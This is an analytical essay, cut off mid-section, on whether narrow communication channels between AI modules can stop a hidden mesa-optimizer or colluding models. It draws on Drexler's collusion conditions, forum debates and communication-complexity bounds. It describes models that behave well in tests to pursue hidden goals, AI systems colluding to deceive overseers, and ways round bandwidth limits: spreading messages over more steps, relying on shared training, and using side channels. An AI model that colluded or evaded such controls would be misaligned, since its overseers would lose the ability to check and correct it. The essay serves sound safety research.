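# How many bits per step separate modules need to pursue a goal together

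## The proposal to limit AI modules by narrow channels

Some proposals for safer artificial intelligence divide a system into modules that can exchange only small messages. One module might read a company's mail while another places orders with its suppliers, and the link between them would carry a few bits at a time. Part of the appeal is that small parts with few connections are easier to test and replace. Designers also hope that a hidden process with its own goal could not spread across the modules, because its parts would have too little contact to work together.

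The proposal is meant to address the risk of a hidden mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on. Training adjusts a network until its outputs score well, regardless of why they do. If engineers train an agent in mazes where a green sign always marks the exit, the agent may learn to look for green signs, and it will score perfectly until someone moves the sign. That agent is harmless, but one that can plan and has a goal its designers do not share might behave well in tests as part of its plan to reach that goal.

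Planning requires, among other things, a picture of the situation, a way to predict what an action will lead to, and a means of acting. In one large network, these parts have wide connections between them, and an outsider can hardly tell which part does what. If designers put the knowledge in one module and the means of acting in another, a planner that needs both has to pass partial results between them. Cross-module optimization is search or planning toward one objective whose parts run in different modules, and a narrow channel looks like a good way to restrict it. A module big enough to hold a complete mesa-optimizer would still be dangerous on its own, because a narrow channel limits only what that module can get from the others.

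### Bits, steps and the total budget

A module is a component that has its own inputs, does its own computation, and exchanges information with other components only through stated channels. A channel is any path by which one module's state can affect another's, whether or not anyone designed it as one. A step is one turn of interaction, in which each channel carries at most one message. The bandwidth R is the largest number of bits a channel can carry in one step. Over T steps, a channel can carry at most R × T bits, which is its total budget.

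Suppose the mail module and the ordering module share one channel, through which one can send the other R = 8 bits per step. Eight bits can distinguish 2⁸ = 256 messages, which is about as much information as one typed character. If R stays at 8, the total after 1,000 steps is 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 bits, or 1,000 characters, the length of a fairly long paragraph. By then, the module could have sent any of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of messages, a number with about 2,400 digits. After a million steps, the total is a million characters, the length of a long novel.

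### The argument in four premises

The case for narrow channels rarely appears in a form that one could check line by line. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Joint pursuit of a goal needs information from both modules.
2. That information can pass between them only through the stated channel.
3. The channel carries at most R bits per step.
4. R bits per step is too little for harmful joint optimization.

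If all four hold, the two modules cannot together pursue a harmful goal.

A designer can make premise 3 true by building an 8-bit link, but the other premises are claims about tasks and the world. Premise 1 fails if both modules already hold the information they need, for instance because they learned it in the same training. Premise 2 fails if the ordering module can learn something from the state of a warehouse that the mail module has influenced. Premise 4 concerns a rate, but many tasks need only a certain total number of bits. To divert an order, for example, the mail module may have to pass on a supplier's name of, say, twenty characters. This is too long for one 8-bit step, but the module can send it over twenty steps, and the modules have a thousand. The following sections examine premises 1, 2 and 4, and the conditions under which a limit like the one in premise 3 is enough.

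### Drexler's conditions for and against collusion

The best-known case for safety through separate modules comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer whose early work was on nanotechnology. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) restates a section of *Reframing Superintelligence*, an earlier report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler says the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

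Drexler starts from systems that answer questions at a superhuman level and that nobody has reason to trust. Several of them could check each other's answers. The familiar objection is that they would collude to deceive the people asking. Drexler replies that collusion is easy under some conditions and hard under others, and that designers choose the conditions. He pairs each condition that makes collusion easy with one that makes it hard, and designers might want each of the latter for other reasons too.

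| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Why a designer might want the hindering condition anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Several systems competing to make proposals give better and more reliable answers |
| Collusion works even if some actors defect | Collusion fails unless every actor joins | Varied critics find poor or misleading answers, and any one of them can expose the rest |
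| Similar actors, with shared histories and objectives | Diverse actors, with different histories or opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have opposed jobs to begin with |
| Free communication between any pair | Constrained communication, through limited causal channels | Few, deliberately chosen connections keep out unwanted dependencies |
| Iterated decision processes with observable actions | Single-move decision processes with limited observability | Fixed models, applied to one problem after another, give stable results |
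| Common knowledge of all these circumstances | No shared knowledge of strategically relevant circumstances | Training can give each system what its own task requires and leave out the rest |

The third column contains most of the argument that the measures are practical. Developers whose safety measures make a product worse tend to lose to competitors that skip them. Drexler claims that these measures do the product little harm, because good engineering already favors them. He sketches an organization built this way, which he calls an agency architecture, and which divides work much as human organizations already do. AI models compete to propose plans and to criticize them. Humans choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems. Specialized agents carry out the chosen plan in small tasks, each with a budget and a schedule, and other systems monitor the work and report to people.

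Of Drexler's six conditions, constrained communication corresponds loosely to premises 2 and 3. Drexler wants to limit which components can affect which others, but he gives no figure in bits and does not ask for every link to be narrow. In a comment on a related design, he accepts messages that no human can interpret among the models that draft and test proposals, because he thinks natural language is too poor for design work even among people. He does require the resulting plan to be intelligible. Such a system would have broad, opaque channels inside its drafting stage and a bottleneck only after it. The four-premise argument is therefore stricter than Drexler's proposal, since it puts a number on one of the six conditions and relies on that limit alone in place of all six.

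The fifth row bears on whether to limit the bits per step or the total. In a single-move process, T equals 1, so the total budget equals the bandwidth and the mail module gets only its 8 bits. The budget accumulates in an iterated process, but not when the process starts afresh on each problem with nothing carried over. Drexler infers "history-blind, single-move decisions" from fixed models, but a model with frozen weights still has a history if it receives its earlier messages as input or can read notes it left in a file. The inference therefore also assumes that somebody clears these messages and notes between problems. Agents that work for hours on one task cannot have them cleared, because the task depends on them, so these agents belong in the left-hand column however narrow their channels are.

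Drexler's lists also treat the modules as actors, each of which might consider whether to join a conspiracy. In a mesa-optimizer spread over several modules, however, no single module needs to have a goal. Three of the hindering conditions are much weaker for such a system. No module can choose to defect, and adding modules does not add parties to persuade. Modules that engineers train together on a common score also have a shared history, which the third row
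lists as a condition that helps collusion. The main remaining obstacles are the limits on communication and repetition.

### The replies

In 2022, Drexler posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, and commenters disagreed about what he had shown. He was disputing the claim that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, so in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* he does not count responses of the form "I can think of something similar that won't work" as objections.

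Drexler read several of Adam Jermyn's responses this way. The one most relevant to narrow channels was Jermyn's doubt that anybody can meaningfully constrain what passes between models that interact over the internet. Jermyn expected many models to end up there, because that is where the economic value is. Drexler restated the doubt in logical form as a claim that there are some channels for which one of six mechanisms might not work, given flawed security. He did not find that very worrying, though he granted that it matters for building robust systems.

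Jermyn thought this standard unhelpful, because people deciding which approaches to pursue need to know how likely an approach is to work, as well as whether some version of it could. Drexler agreed that such considerations matter, and the exchange on communication ended there, without any account of how to constrain models on an open network. Drexler's answer is a sound reply to the claim that collusion is inevitable. It is much less useful to a designer who relies on a narrow channel alone, because there is no other safeguard if the channel fails to prevent collusion. Drexler's text also assumes that a system's inputs can be constrained, which he thinks follows from the nature of digital systems. Jermyn doubts that assumption. It seems reasonable to grant it for modules inside one data centre with a fixed set of links, but not for agents that browse the web.

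Jermyn's second concern was that two copies of one model may have no reason to betray each other if each treats the other's choice as its own, and Jermyn knew of no way to engineer systems that reason more narrowly. Drexler conceded more on this point. Copies will always "collude" in the trivial sense that they give the same answer, deceptive or not, to the same input, and they might also back each other up on different inputs. He concluded that, for some purposes, a design has to treat any number of copies as a single source of information. But he thought some constraints would work even on copies. Copies without a shared clock cannot easily time their actions to coincide. An auditor can restart a copy from a saved state and probe it repeatedly, which makes some deceptions unwise. Constrained communication can rule out coordination that requires new shared knowledge.

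The word "new" in that last clause matters because a cap on messages does not affect what both modules knew before the first message. Jermyn had pointed out that large language models share a great deal of knowledge, since their developers train them on a large part of everything ever written. Drexler again answered that this holds for some models and some tasks, and that designers can use others.

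Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, made what he called the standard argument against the proposal. If twenty entities much smarter than their designers would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it would take some hubris to expect that they won't find a way to cooperate. Each could model the others and cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return. This coordination requires no messages, so no limit on R would prevent it. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem", and he appealed to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had asked in 2015 for the explicit assumptions behind the fear of collusion. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He conceded that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would surely contain a defector, but the harder question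 is which systems current training methods can produce.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Drexler had a theorem, so they argued over who should have to supply one. Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what use they would be against stronger ones built a few months later. Drexler replied that systems "weak" in this sense can still excel at bounded tasks such as engineering design and strategic planning, and that people could use them to prepare defences before the stronger ones arrive. He has also denied that his argument needs weak systems. He thinks collusion is fragile even among superintelligent systems, under conditions that are natural to implement.

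Another commenter questioned the first row of the table, pointing out that authoritarian rulers purge their inner circles to keep them small, apparently because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough support for a coup. Drexler responded that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans, and that deliberately making AI systems diverse can almost guarantee that they don't share goals. The commenter accepted that a larger group can make conspiracy either easier or harder.

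David A. Dalrymple, a researcher who posts under the name davidad, partly agrees with both Drexler and Yudkowsky. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he finds it convincing that collusion can be made very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and large ensembles. He agrees with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained two-player game, the probability of collusion probably approaches 1 as capabilities grow. His example is debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Two modules joined by a channel are also a pair, so his agreement with Drexler applies to them only to the extent that the channel constrains them.

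Davidad himself prefers to restrict what a message can do. Some search programs, such as solvers that check whether a set of logical constraints has a solution, use guesses to decide where to look first. A bad guess slows the program but leaves the answer correct. Davidad thinks an untrusted AI that supplied only the guesses would have a rather ineffectual channel for coordinating with other AIs or gaining power in the world. This limit seems more promising than a low R because, unlike a cap on message length, it does not weaken as the steps add up. It could still leak information, since another module could measure how long the program ran.

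A later essay uses a political analogy to argue against this hope. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that powerful parties who hate each other often combine against weaker ones because they have broader channels to one another than to the weak. Its main example is a tribe that tries to play two rival colonial powers against each other by making one of them a sensible offer. The powers meet far more often with each other than with the tribe, and hints of the offer leak out in their bargaining. The rival then makes a better offer, and the two powers settle at the tribe's expense, even though neither is loyal to the other.

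The story is only an imperfect analogy for AI, since colonial envoys talk freely and a narrow-channel design is meant to prevent modules from doing so. But the two powers gain their advantage mostly from how often they meet (T), and much less from how much they can say at each meeting (R). The mail module and the ordering module may exchange a thousand messages in the time it takes a manager to read one weekly summary, and capping each message at 8 bits would not change that ratio.

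## How many bits a joint task needs in total

Neither Drexler nor his critics estimate how much information two modules would have to exchange to pursue a goal together. Computer scientists have studied a closely related question since 1979, when Andrew Yao asked how many bits several machines must exchange to solve a problem when each holds only part of the input. He counted only the bits exchanged, not computing time or memory. His question grew into the field of communication complexity.

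The basic model has two players, called Alice and Bob. Alice holds a string x of n bits, Bob holds a string y of n bits, and neither can see the other's. They want to know the value of some function f(x, y). Before they see their inputs, they agree on a protocol, a rule that determines who sends what, based on the sender's own input and the messages so far. The full sequence of messages in one run is the transcript. The communication complexity of f is the number of bits in the longest transcript of a protocol that works on every input, using the protocol for which this number is smallest. For a yes-or-no question it is at most n + 1, because Alice can send her whole string and Bob can reply with the answer.

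In this model, both players have unlimited computing power and choose their protocol together in advance. A lower bound therefore holds for any two modules, however capable they are and however thoroughly joint training has prepared them for each other, which makes it useful to anyone worried about hidden planners. Upper bounds are somewhat less reliable as a guide to what trained modules will do, because there can be a protocol that uses few bits but that no training process would find.

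### Comparing two strings

Suppose the mail module and the ordering module each keep a copy of an 8,000-bit supplier list and need to check that the copies are still identical. A short proof shows that if the check must never be wrong, they can do no better than send the whole list.

If a protocol always gives the right answer and never uses more than c bits, it has at most 2ᶜ different transcripts. There are 2ⁿ cases in which both players hold the same string. If c were smaller than n, there would be fewer transcripts than such cases, so for some two different strings, a and b, the players would exchange the same messages when both hold a as when both hold b.

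Now suppose Alice holds a and Bob holds b. Alice's first message depends only on a, so it is the first message of the shared transcript. Bob has received what he would have received if Alice also held b, so he replies with the next message of the shared transcript. The same reasoning applies to every later message. At the end, Alice cannot tell this run from the one in which both hold a, and Bob cannot tell it from the one in which both hold b, so both wrongly announce that the strings are equal. Therefore c is at least n, and the modules need 8,000 bits, or 1,000 steps at 8 bits each.

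The argument works because the inputs that lead to one transcript always form a rectangle, meaning that if a transcript fits the pairs (a, a) and (b, b), it also fits the mixed pairs (a, b) and (b, a). Computer scientists call the equal pairs a fooling set, and *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) lists fooling sets among the techniques for proving such lower bounds.

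Two modules, Alice and Bob, can test whether their n-bit strings x and y are equal by sending only a few bits, if they accept a small chance of error and share random bits drawn before the interaction starts. They use n of these bits as a random string r. Alice looks only at the positions where r has a 1, counts how many of her own bits there are 1, and tells Bob in one bit whether the count is odd or even. Bob compares this with whether his own count is odd or even. If x and y are equal, the two results always match. If x and y differ, pick one position where they do. Whatever r holds elsewhere, its bit at this position decides whether the results match, and that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One bit from Alice therefore exposes a difference half the time. If she sends twenty bits, each computed with a fresh random string, the chance of missing a difference is 1/2²⁰, just under one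 in a million.

The number of bits needed does not depend on the length of the list. Twenty bits, which fit into three steps, are enough for a list of 8,000 bits or 8 billion. Two modules can easily get all the shared randomness they need by running the same pseudorandom generator from the same seed. If they share no randomness, Alice can pick the random bits herself and tell Bob which ones she picked, and the number of extra bits this takes grows only with the logarithm of n.

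### Finding a common entry

Some tasks need many bits even when the modules can use randomness. Suppose the mail module can work out which of 8,000 suppliers would pay for a diverted order, and the ordering module knows which suppliers it can use without a manager's signature. A corrupt deal needs a supplier on both lists. Checking whether one exists is the set disjointness problem, in which Alice and Bob each hold a subset of n items and must determine whether the subsets have any item in common. In 1992, Alexander Razborov simplified an earlier proof that the number of bits needed stays proportional to n, even if the players share random bits and accept a constant error rate.

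The equality test fails here because it only checks whether two strings are identical. Two lists of suppliers will differ in thousands of places whether or not they share a supplier, so finding a difference doesn't help determine whether they overlap.

Razborov's proof uses inputs in which each set contains about a quarter of the items and the two sets share either one item or none. Other inputs can require far fewer bits. If each list held a random half of the suppliers, the mail module could name a supplier from its own list in 13 bits, and the ordering module could answer yes or no in one. Each attempt would succeed about half the time, so the modules would find a match after about 28 bits on average. Communication complexity measures the worst case, so a designer who relies on it here has to argue that opportunities for harm are rare.

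### What a question saves

The order in which modules send messages can matter as much as the number of bits. Suppose one module holds a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and the other needs one of them. If only the table holder can send, its message must let the other module recover any entry. Any two different tables differ in at least one entry, so each of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables needs its own message, and the message must be 1,024 bits long. Tolerating some errors lowers this figure only by a constant factor. If the module that needs the entry sends first, it can send the entry's number in 10 bits and receive the entry in 1. At 8 bits per step, the lookup takes 3 steps with a request and 128 without. For tasks like this, a one-way link restricts the modules much more than its bandwidth suggests.

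Chains of such questions lead to a problem called pointer jumping, or pointer chasing. Alice has a table of n entries, each of which names an entry in Bob's table, and each of Bob's entries names one in Alice's. The players start at Alice's first entry and follow k pointers back and forth to find where the chain ends. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) describes the obvious protocol, in which the players take turns announcing the next pointer. This takes k rounds and about k × log₂ n bits. With tables of about a million entries (2²⁰) and ten pointers, this means ten messages of 20 bits, or 200 bits in total.

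In the early 1990s, Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson proved that if the players must never err, allowing one fewer message raises the number of bits needed for a short chain from a multiple of log n to nearly a multiple of n, an exponential increase. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (2025) gives a newer proof with an explicit minimum of n/8 bits. In the example, that is 131,072 bits, up from 200.

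The reason is much the same as with the table. A player who will not get another turn has to cover every place the chain might still lead. Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, describe a simple way to do this when the players only need to know whether the last pointer is odd or even. Each player sends one bit for every entry in their table at the start, so the last message is no longer needed.

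Players who accept some errors can do better, though not by much unless the chain is long. In a protocol by Nisan and Wigderson, the players use shared random bits to pick about 10n/k positions and tell each other what their tables hold there. They then follow the chain as usual, but can skip a message when it passes through one of those positions. This takes on the order of (n/k + k) × log n bits in total. Mao and colleagues proved that any protocol with one round too few needs at least on the order of n/k + k bits, so the total can't be improved by much.

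A missing round matters less as chains get longer. Fischer and colleagues proved that players need on the order of k × log(n/k) bits even with unlimited rounds. Once k exceeds the square root of n, about a thousand in the example, this is already close to the number of bits used by the protocol with one round fewer. By the same bound, if every link in a long joint plan depends on the one before and the links alternate between two modules, no code can bring the total much below one pointer per link.

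A limit on rounds therefore mainly restricts modules that rarely communicate. Two modules that take turns sending one batch of messages a night would need either ten nights or a great deal of bandwidth for the ten-link chain. Two modules that interact thousands of times an hour have enough rounds to complete it by sending only the 200 bits.

### Agreement without full disclosure

For some joint plans, the modules may need only roughly equal estimates rather than an exact answer, for example of the chance that a manager will notice a diverted order. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann considered two reasoners who start from a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence, and update it correctly. He proved that if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on, the two estimates must be equal.

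Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves an upper bound on how many messages Alice and Bob need to exchange before they roughly agree. They take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. After at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much either of them knows, their estimates lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, they need at most 64 messages to agree within a quarter with a probability of three quarters. Aaronson had first conjectured that the conversation might take absurdly long, which would have explained why honest people still disagree.

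The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over all the situations the prior allows. This average rises as the players learn, because estimates based on more evidence vary more widely. When Alice announces her estimate, Bob updates his own to account for everything hers conveys. The average square of his new estimate then exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared gap between the two. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message therefore raises the average by more than δε². Since the estimates lie between 0 and 1, the average can't exceed 1, so the process must stop within 1/(δε²) messages.

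An estimate is a real number and could take many bits to write down, but Aaronson showed that 2-bit messages are enough. Each message indicates only whether the sender's estimate is well above, well below or close to what an outside listener would believe. The number of messages stays of the same order, though his proof, which he did not try to tighten, allows 3,072 times as many. In the example this would be about 393,000 bits, so the guarantee is impressive only for modules that know far more than 393,000 bits. He also extended the theorem to N agents in a network where a message needs at most d hops to get between any two of them. They need on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages.

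Agreement takes few bits because it is a weak requirement. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) illustrates this with two random bits. Alice and Bob each see one bit and estimate the chance that the two differ. Each puts it at one half, so they agree before communicating, and they could go on announcing "one half" forever. If they told each other their bits, they would know the answer. The paper also gives a condition under which agreement does imply accuracy. The players' evidence must be substitutable, meaning that each piece is worth less to somebody who already has the other, as with two copies of a document but not two halves of a password.

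Pooling all knowledge can take many more bits than agreeing. Aaronson notes that if f is a randomly chosen function of both inputs, the players need on the order of n bits to estimate its value to within a tenth with high probability.

Trained modules are not ideal reasoners. Aaronson devised a version for agents with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, and he called it impractical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) removes much of this obstacle with protocols that run in polynomial time and need no assumption about how the data arise. Trained modules might therefore reach agreement without much computation. Whether this would help them carry out a plan depends on how the designer has split the knowledge between them.

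### Tests on language-model agents

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) compared language models with these theoretical limits. Chu and Shen used two open-weight Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and a small Gemma 4 model as a check. The tasks were synthetic so that they could calculate the best possible prediction for each case. In the main experiments, they limited the messages between agents to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per case.

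One task resembles the puzzle of the two bits. One agent knows the connector type, capacity and temperature rating an order requires, another knows a product's specifications, and together they must predict whether the product fits. They got 44 of 60 predictions right when each reported only its own probability and a standard formula combined them, and all 60 right when a fixed rule passed on the underlying facts. The Qwen models had worked out their own probabilities exactly, so the loss came from the reporting format. The same formula lost nothing in a task where three agents each had an independent sensor reading of one machine. In a third task, Chu and Shen varied how much information the probability reports left out. Across nine settings, the larger Qwen model's measured loss stayed within 0.020 nats of the calculated loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

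In another task, table lookup, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries. With 64 tokens, both Qwen models got all 100 cases right when the agent with the code spoke first. When a fixed rule instead sent as many entries as would fit, without waiting for a question, they got 74 right. Only seven entries fit, and the right one was among them in 29 cases.

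This gap depended on a wordy format that labeled every entry. Chu and Shen also had a program write the manual in hexadecimal digits, each covering four entries. The whole manual then fit into 64 tokens, and the one-way message did as well as the question, with all 50 sampled cases correct. A limit in tokens is therefore a poor substitute for a limit in bits. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 can carry 16 bits, so 64 such tokens could in principle hold a table of 1,024 one-bit entries.

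A module can receive all the information it needs and still fail to use it. A manual of 1,024 entries took up to 251 tokens in hexadecimal, and the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly when given the whole manual and the code. Agents that asked first got all 25 right and delivered only 28 tokens per case, but they used about eight times as much computation in total. The Qwen model also got all 25 right from the full manual when Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, so the obstacle was computation, which Yao's model leaves out.

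Asking first can also go wrong. Gemma left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and answered 35 cases correctly, compared with 37 with one-way messages. Such mistakes should not reassure a designer much, because Chu and Shen gave their agents instructions but did not train them to communicate under a limit. Joint training might well remove the mistakes, though it could not recover information that a message format leaves out.

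With more than two agents, the amount of communication needed depends on the task in a similar way. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) proved how many messages three kinds of task require when an input of N items is divided equally among w agents. They modelled each agent as a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each message is a single token from a vocabulary that may grow with the input, so it can carry on the order of log N bits.

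| Task | Example | Messages needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find the value stored under a given key | A constant number, whatever w is | Only the agent that has the entry needs to report it |
| State tracking | Tell whether a long string has an odd or even number of 1s | Proportional to w | Every agent's share can change the answer |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Find the boss of the friend of George, or follow a longer chain of k relations | Proportional to k | Each answer determines the next question |

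Recall takes so few bits only because every agent already has the key, but in the private lookup, the question accounts for 10 of the 11 bits. Multi-hop reasoning is close to pointer jumping, and its proof also considers the case where two agents hold the relevant facts in alternation.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that if a task needs only a constant number of messages however finely one divides the input, a single agent with the whole input could finish it in a constant number of reasoning steps. On such tasks, spreading a process over several modules would give it access to more information but would not speed up its reasoning.

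Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which followed fixed protocols. For odd-or-even questions on strings of 16 to 512 bits, the best method was a tree of agents that combined partial results, and its lead grew as the strings got longer. For chains of 4 to 20 relations, each agent held 20 of up to 500 facts. Step-by-step questioning generally beat a vote among eight agents that had each seen all the facts, and reasoning took longer as the chains grew. With only four relations the vote sometimes won, perhaps because every exchange is another chance for a mistake. By their formula, if each agent independently errs one time in a thousand, a tree that combines 512 bits in pairs gives the wrong answer in about 32% of runs.

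### What this means for premise 1

According to premise 1, pursuing a goal jointly needs information from both modules. This is true whenever the right action depends on what both of them know, but it doesn't set a useful minimum number of bits. Shared training can reduce the number needed to almost nothing. For example, if training has given both modules the same list of 256 plans, and only the mail module can see which plan suits the day's circumstances, it can send its choice in 8 bits, which takes a single step. At the other extreme, searching reliably for one rare opportunity takes a number of bits proportional to the size of the whole input.

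A designer can therefore rely on premise 1 only together with a claim about the task, but the designer does not know which tasks a hidden goal involves. Even when a task needs many bits, the lower bounds rule out only a process that succeeds reliably in the worst case with fewer bits. A harmful process might need to succeed only occasionally, and how much a few bits can raise its chances is a separate question.

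## Trading bandwidth for time

Premise 4 is that R bits per step are too few for harmful joint optimization. But if a task needs a fixed total number of bits, a lower rate only makes the task take longer.

To see how much longer, take a system of any number of modules and draw a line that divides them into two groups. Suppose that k channels cross the line, each with bandwidth R. Computer scientists call these channels a cut. Now let Alice do the work of all the modules on one side and Bob the work of all the modules on the other. To imitate one step of the system, they only have to send each other the messages that cross the line, which come to at most kR bits. If the system finishes a task in T steps, Alice and Bob can therefore finish it with at most kRT bits. If the task needs C bits in the worst case, kRT can't be smaller than C, so

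T ≥ C / (kR).

The argument works for any line and assumes nothing about what the modules compute. For a task with C = 1,000,000 and a single channel, it gives these minimum times:

| Bandwidth | Steps | At 1,000 steps per second | At one step per second | At one step per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 11.6 days | 2,738 years |
| 17 bits (one token from a vocabulary of 131,072) | 58,824 | 59 seconds | 16 hours | 161 years |
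| 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 1 second | 17 minutes | 2.7 years |

A designer who lowers R from 1,000 bits to 1 gains nothing if the modules also run a thousand times as fast.

Two modules that can store unfinished messages come close to the minimum given by the formula. They split each message of a protocol into pieces of R bits, which adds at most one step per message because the last piece may not be full. A narrow channel therefore slows a task but does not prevent it. Premise 4 is false as a claim about R alone. It can hold only if the number of steps is also limited or the harm has a deadline.

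### Networks with short messages

Computer scientists apply the same reasoning to networks with thousands or millions of processors. Their standard model is called CONGEST. *Distributed algorithms for network diameter and girth* (Peleg, Roditty and Tal, 2012) describes it as a network of n processors that work in lockstep. In each step, called a round, every processor can send each of its neighbors a different message of on the order of log n bits. In a network of a million processors, that is about 20 bits, enough to name one processor.

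Such a network may need to compute its own diameter, which is the largest distance between any two processors. The distance between two processors is the number of links on the shortest path between them. If messages could have any length, every processor could pass on all the information it had, and each would have a full map of the network after about as many steps as the diameter.

But *Networks cannot compute their diameter in sublinear time* (Frischknecht, Holzer and Wattenhofer, 2012) proved that when messages are short, the processors need on the order of n/log n steps to compute the diameter, even in networks where no two of them are more than three links apart.

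A lecture chapter called *Hard Problems* gives a version of the proof using a network whose diameter depends on information split between its two halves. With 4,002 processors, the left half has 1,000 processors named a₁ to a₁₀₀₀, another 1,000 named b₁ to b₁₀₀₀, and a hub linked to all of them. The right half has the same processors, each linked to its counterpart in the left half. Within each half, all the a's are linked to one another, and so are all the b's. Each half can also have any combination of the million possible links between a's and b's, and the combination can differ between the halves.

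The distance from aᵢ on the left to bⱼ on the right is 2 if either half has a link between aᵢ and bⱼ, since the route then needs one step along that link and one step across. Otherwise the distance is 3. All other distances in the network are at most 2. The diameter is therefore 3 exactly when some link is missing from both halves, and checking for such a link is the set disjointness problem with a million items.

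An algorithm that never errs must send a million bits across the middle, and one that may err must send a constant fraction of that. The two halves are connected by 2,001 links, each of which can carry 12 bits in each direction, so k is 4,002 and R is 12. By the formula, an algorithm that never errs needs at least 21 steps. As the network grows, the number of possible links grows with n², but the number of links across the middle grows only with n. With a million processors, the minimum is about 3,100 steps, even though the diameter is still 2 or 3.

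The effect does not require so many links. *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Distributed Distance Computations, Even in Sparse Networks* (2016) proves a minimum on the order of n/log² n steps for a network with relatively few links, only about log n of which join the halves. *New Hardness Results for Planar Graph Problems in P* (2020) needs only two links between the halves, in a network that can be drawn without any links crossing. According to *Sublinear-Time Quantum Computation of the Diameter in CONGEST Networks* (2018), recent lower bounds for this problem all come from disjointness in this way. The paper also shows that quantum messages weaken the bound to roughly its square root, so the delay a narrow link causes depends on the kind of message it carries.

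Adding links does not always save time either. *Distributed Verification and Hardness of Distributed Approximation* (2010) considers a network in which many long paths and a shallow tree connect Alice's end to Bob's. An algorithm that finishes in fewer steps than half the length of a path can make little use of the paths, so the information has to go through the tree. Alice and Bob can simulate such an algorithm by exchanging at most 2dpR bits per step, where d is the number of branches at each fork of the tree and p is its depth. This bound does not depend on the number of paths, so adding more would not help an algorithm that fast.

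In all of these networks, the processors can still find the diameter if they have enough time. *Hard Problems* describes a method in which a token walks along a tree that reaches every processor. Whenever the token arrives at a new processor, it waits for one step. That processor then starts a wave of messages, from which all the others learn their distance to it. Because of the waits, no two waves reach a processor at the same moment, so the messages don't pile up. The procedure takes on the order of n steps, which is within a factor of log n of the minimum.

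### Choosing leaders with one-bit messages

Some tasks that involve a whole network need very little communication. One is choosing local leaders so that no two leaders are neighbors and every processor that isn't a leader has a leader as a neighbor. Computer scientists call such a group a maximal independent set, and wireless networks use it for routing.

Developing flies solve much the same problem. In a fly pupa, cells in clusters of 20 to 30 start out equivalent, and a few become the precursors of sensory bristles. Each precursor produces a protein that stops its neighbors from becoming precursors too. In *A Biological Solution to a Fundamental Distributed Computing Problem*, Afek, Alon and colleagues filmed this process in ten pupae and compared its timing with four random models. Two models fitted the data. In one, a cell becomes more likely to produce a burst of the protein over time,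 and the researchers turned this model into an algorithm.

Each step of the algorithm has two exchanges. In the first, every active processor broadcasts a single bit with a certain probability. In the second, any processor that broadcast a bit but received none becomes a leader and broadcasts again, and its neighbors drop out. The probability starts at about one over the largest number of neighbors any processor has, and it doubles from phase to phase. The low starting probability keeps processors with many neighbors from constantly blocking one another. By the time the probability is high, few of them have many active neighbors left.

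The algorithm takes at most on the order of log² n steps, which for a million processors is some multiple of 400. Each processor must know an upper limit on the size of the network, but not how many neighbors it has, which of them sent a bit, or how many did. The proof assumes that nothing breaks down. *MIS on the fly* (Afek, Alon and Bar-Joseph, 2011) removed several other assumptions and still needed only one-bit signals and on the order of log² n steps. If the processors adjust their probabilities in response to the signals they receive, the expected time falls to the order of log n.

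Randomness is essential, because identical processors that follow a fixed rule would all do the same thing forever. Modules that can draw random bits could use a method like this to divide up roles, for example so that no two neighbors act on the same order. A one-bit limit would hardly slow them down, since whether a processor should lead depends mostly on what happens near it, whereas the diameter depends on the whole network.

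### A Turing machine as two modules

The processors in these networks can do any amount of computing between messages. Much simpler parts, connected by very narrow links, can also carry out any computation together.

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a tape and a head. Each cell of the tape holds one symbol, and the head is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, the head reads the symbol in its cell. Depending on that symbol and its state, it writes a new symbol, changes its state and moves one cell left or right. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program that any computer can run, given enough tape and time.

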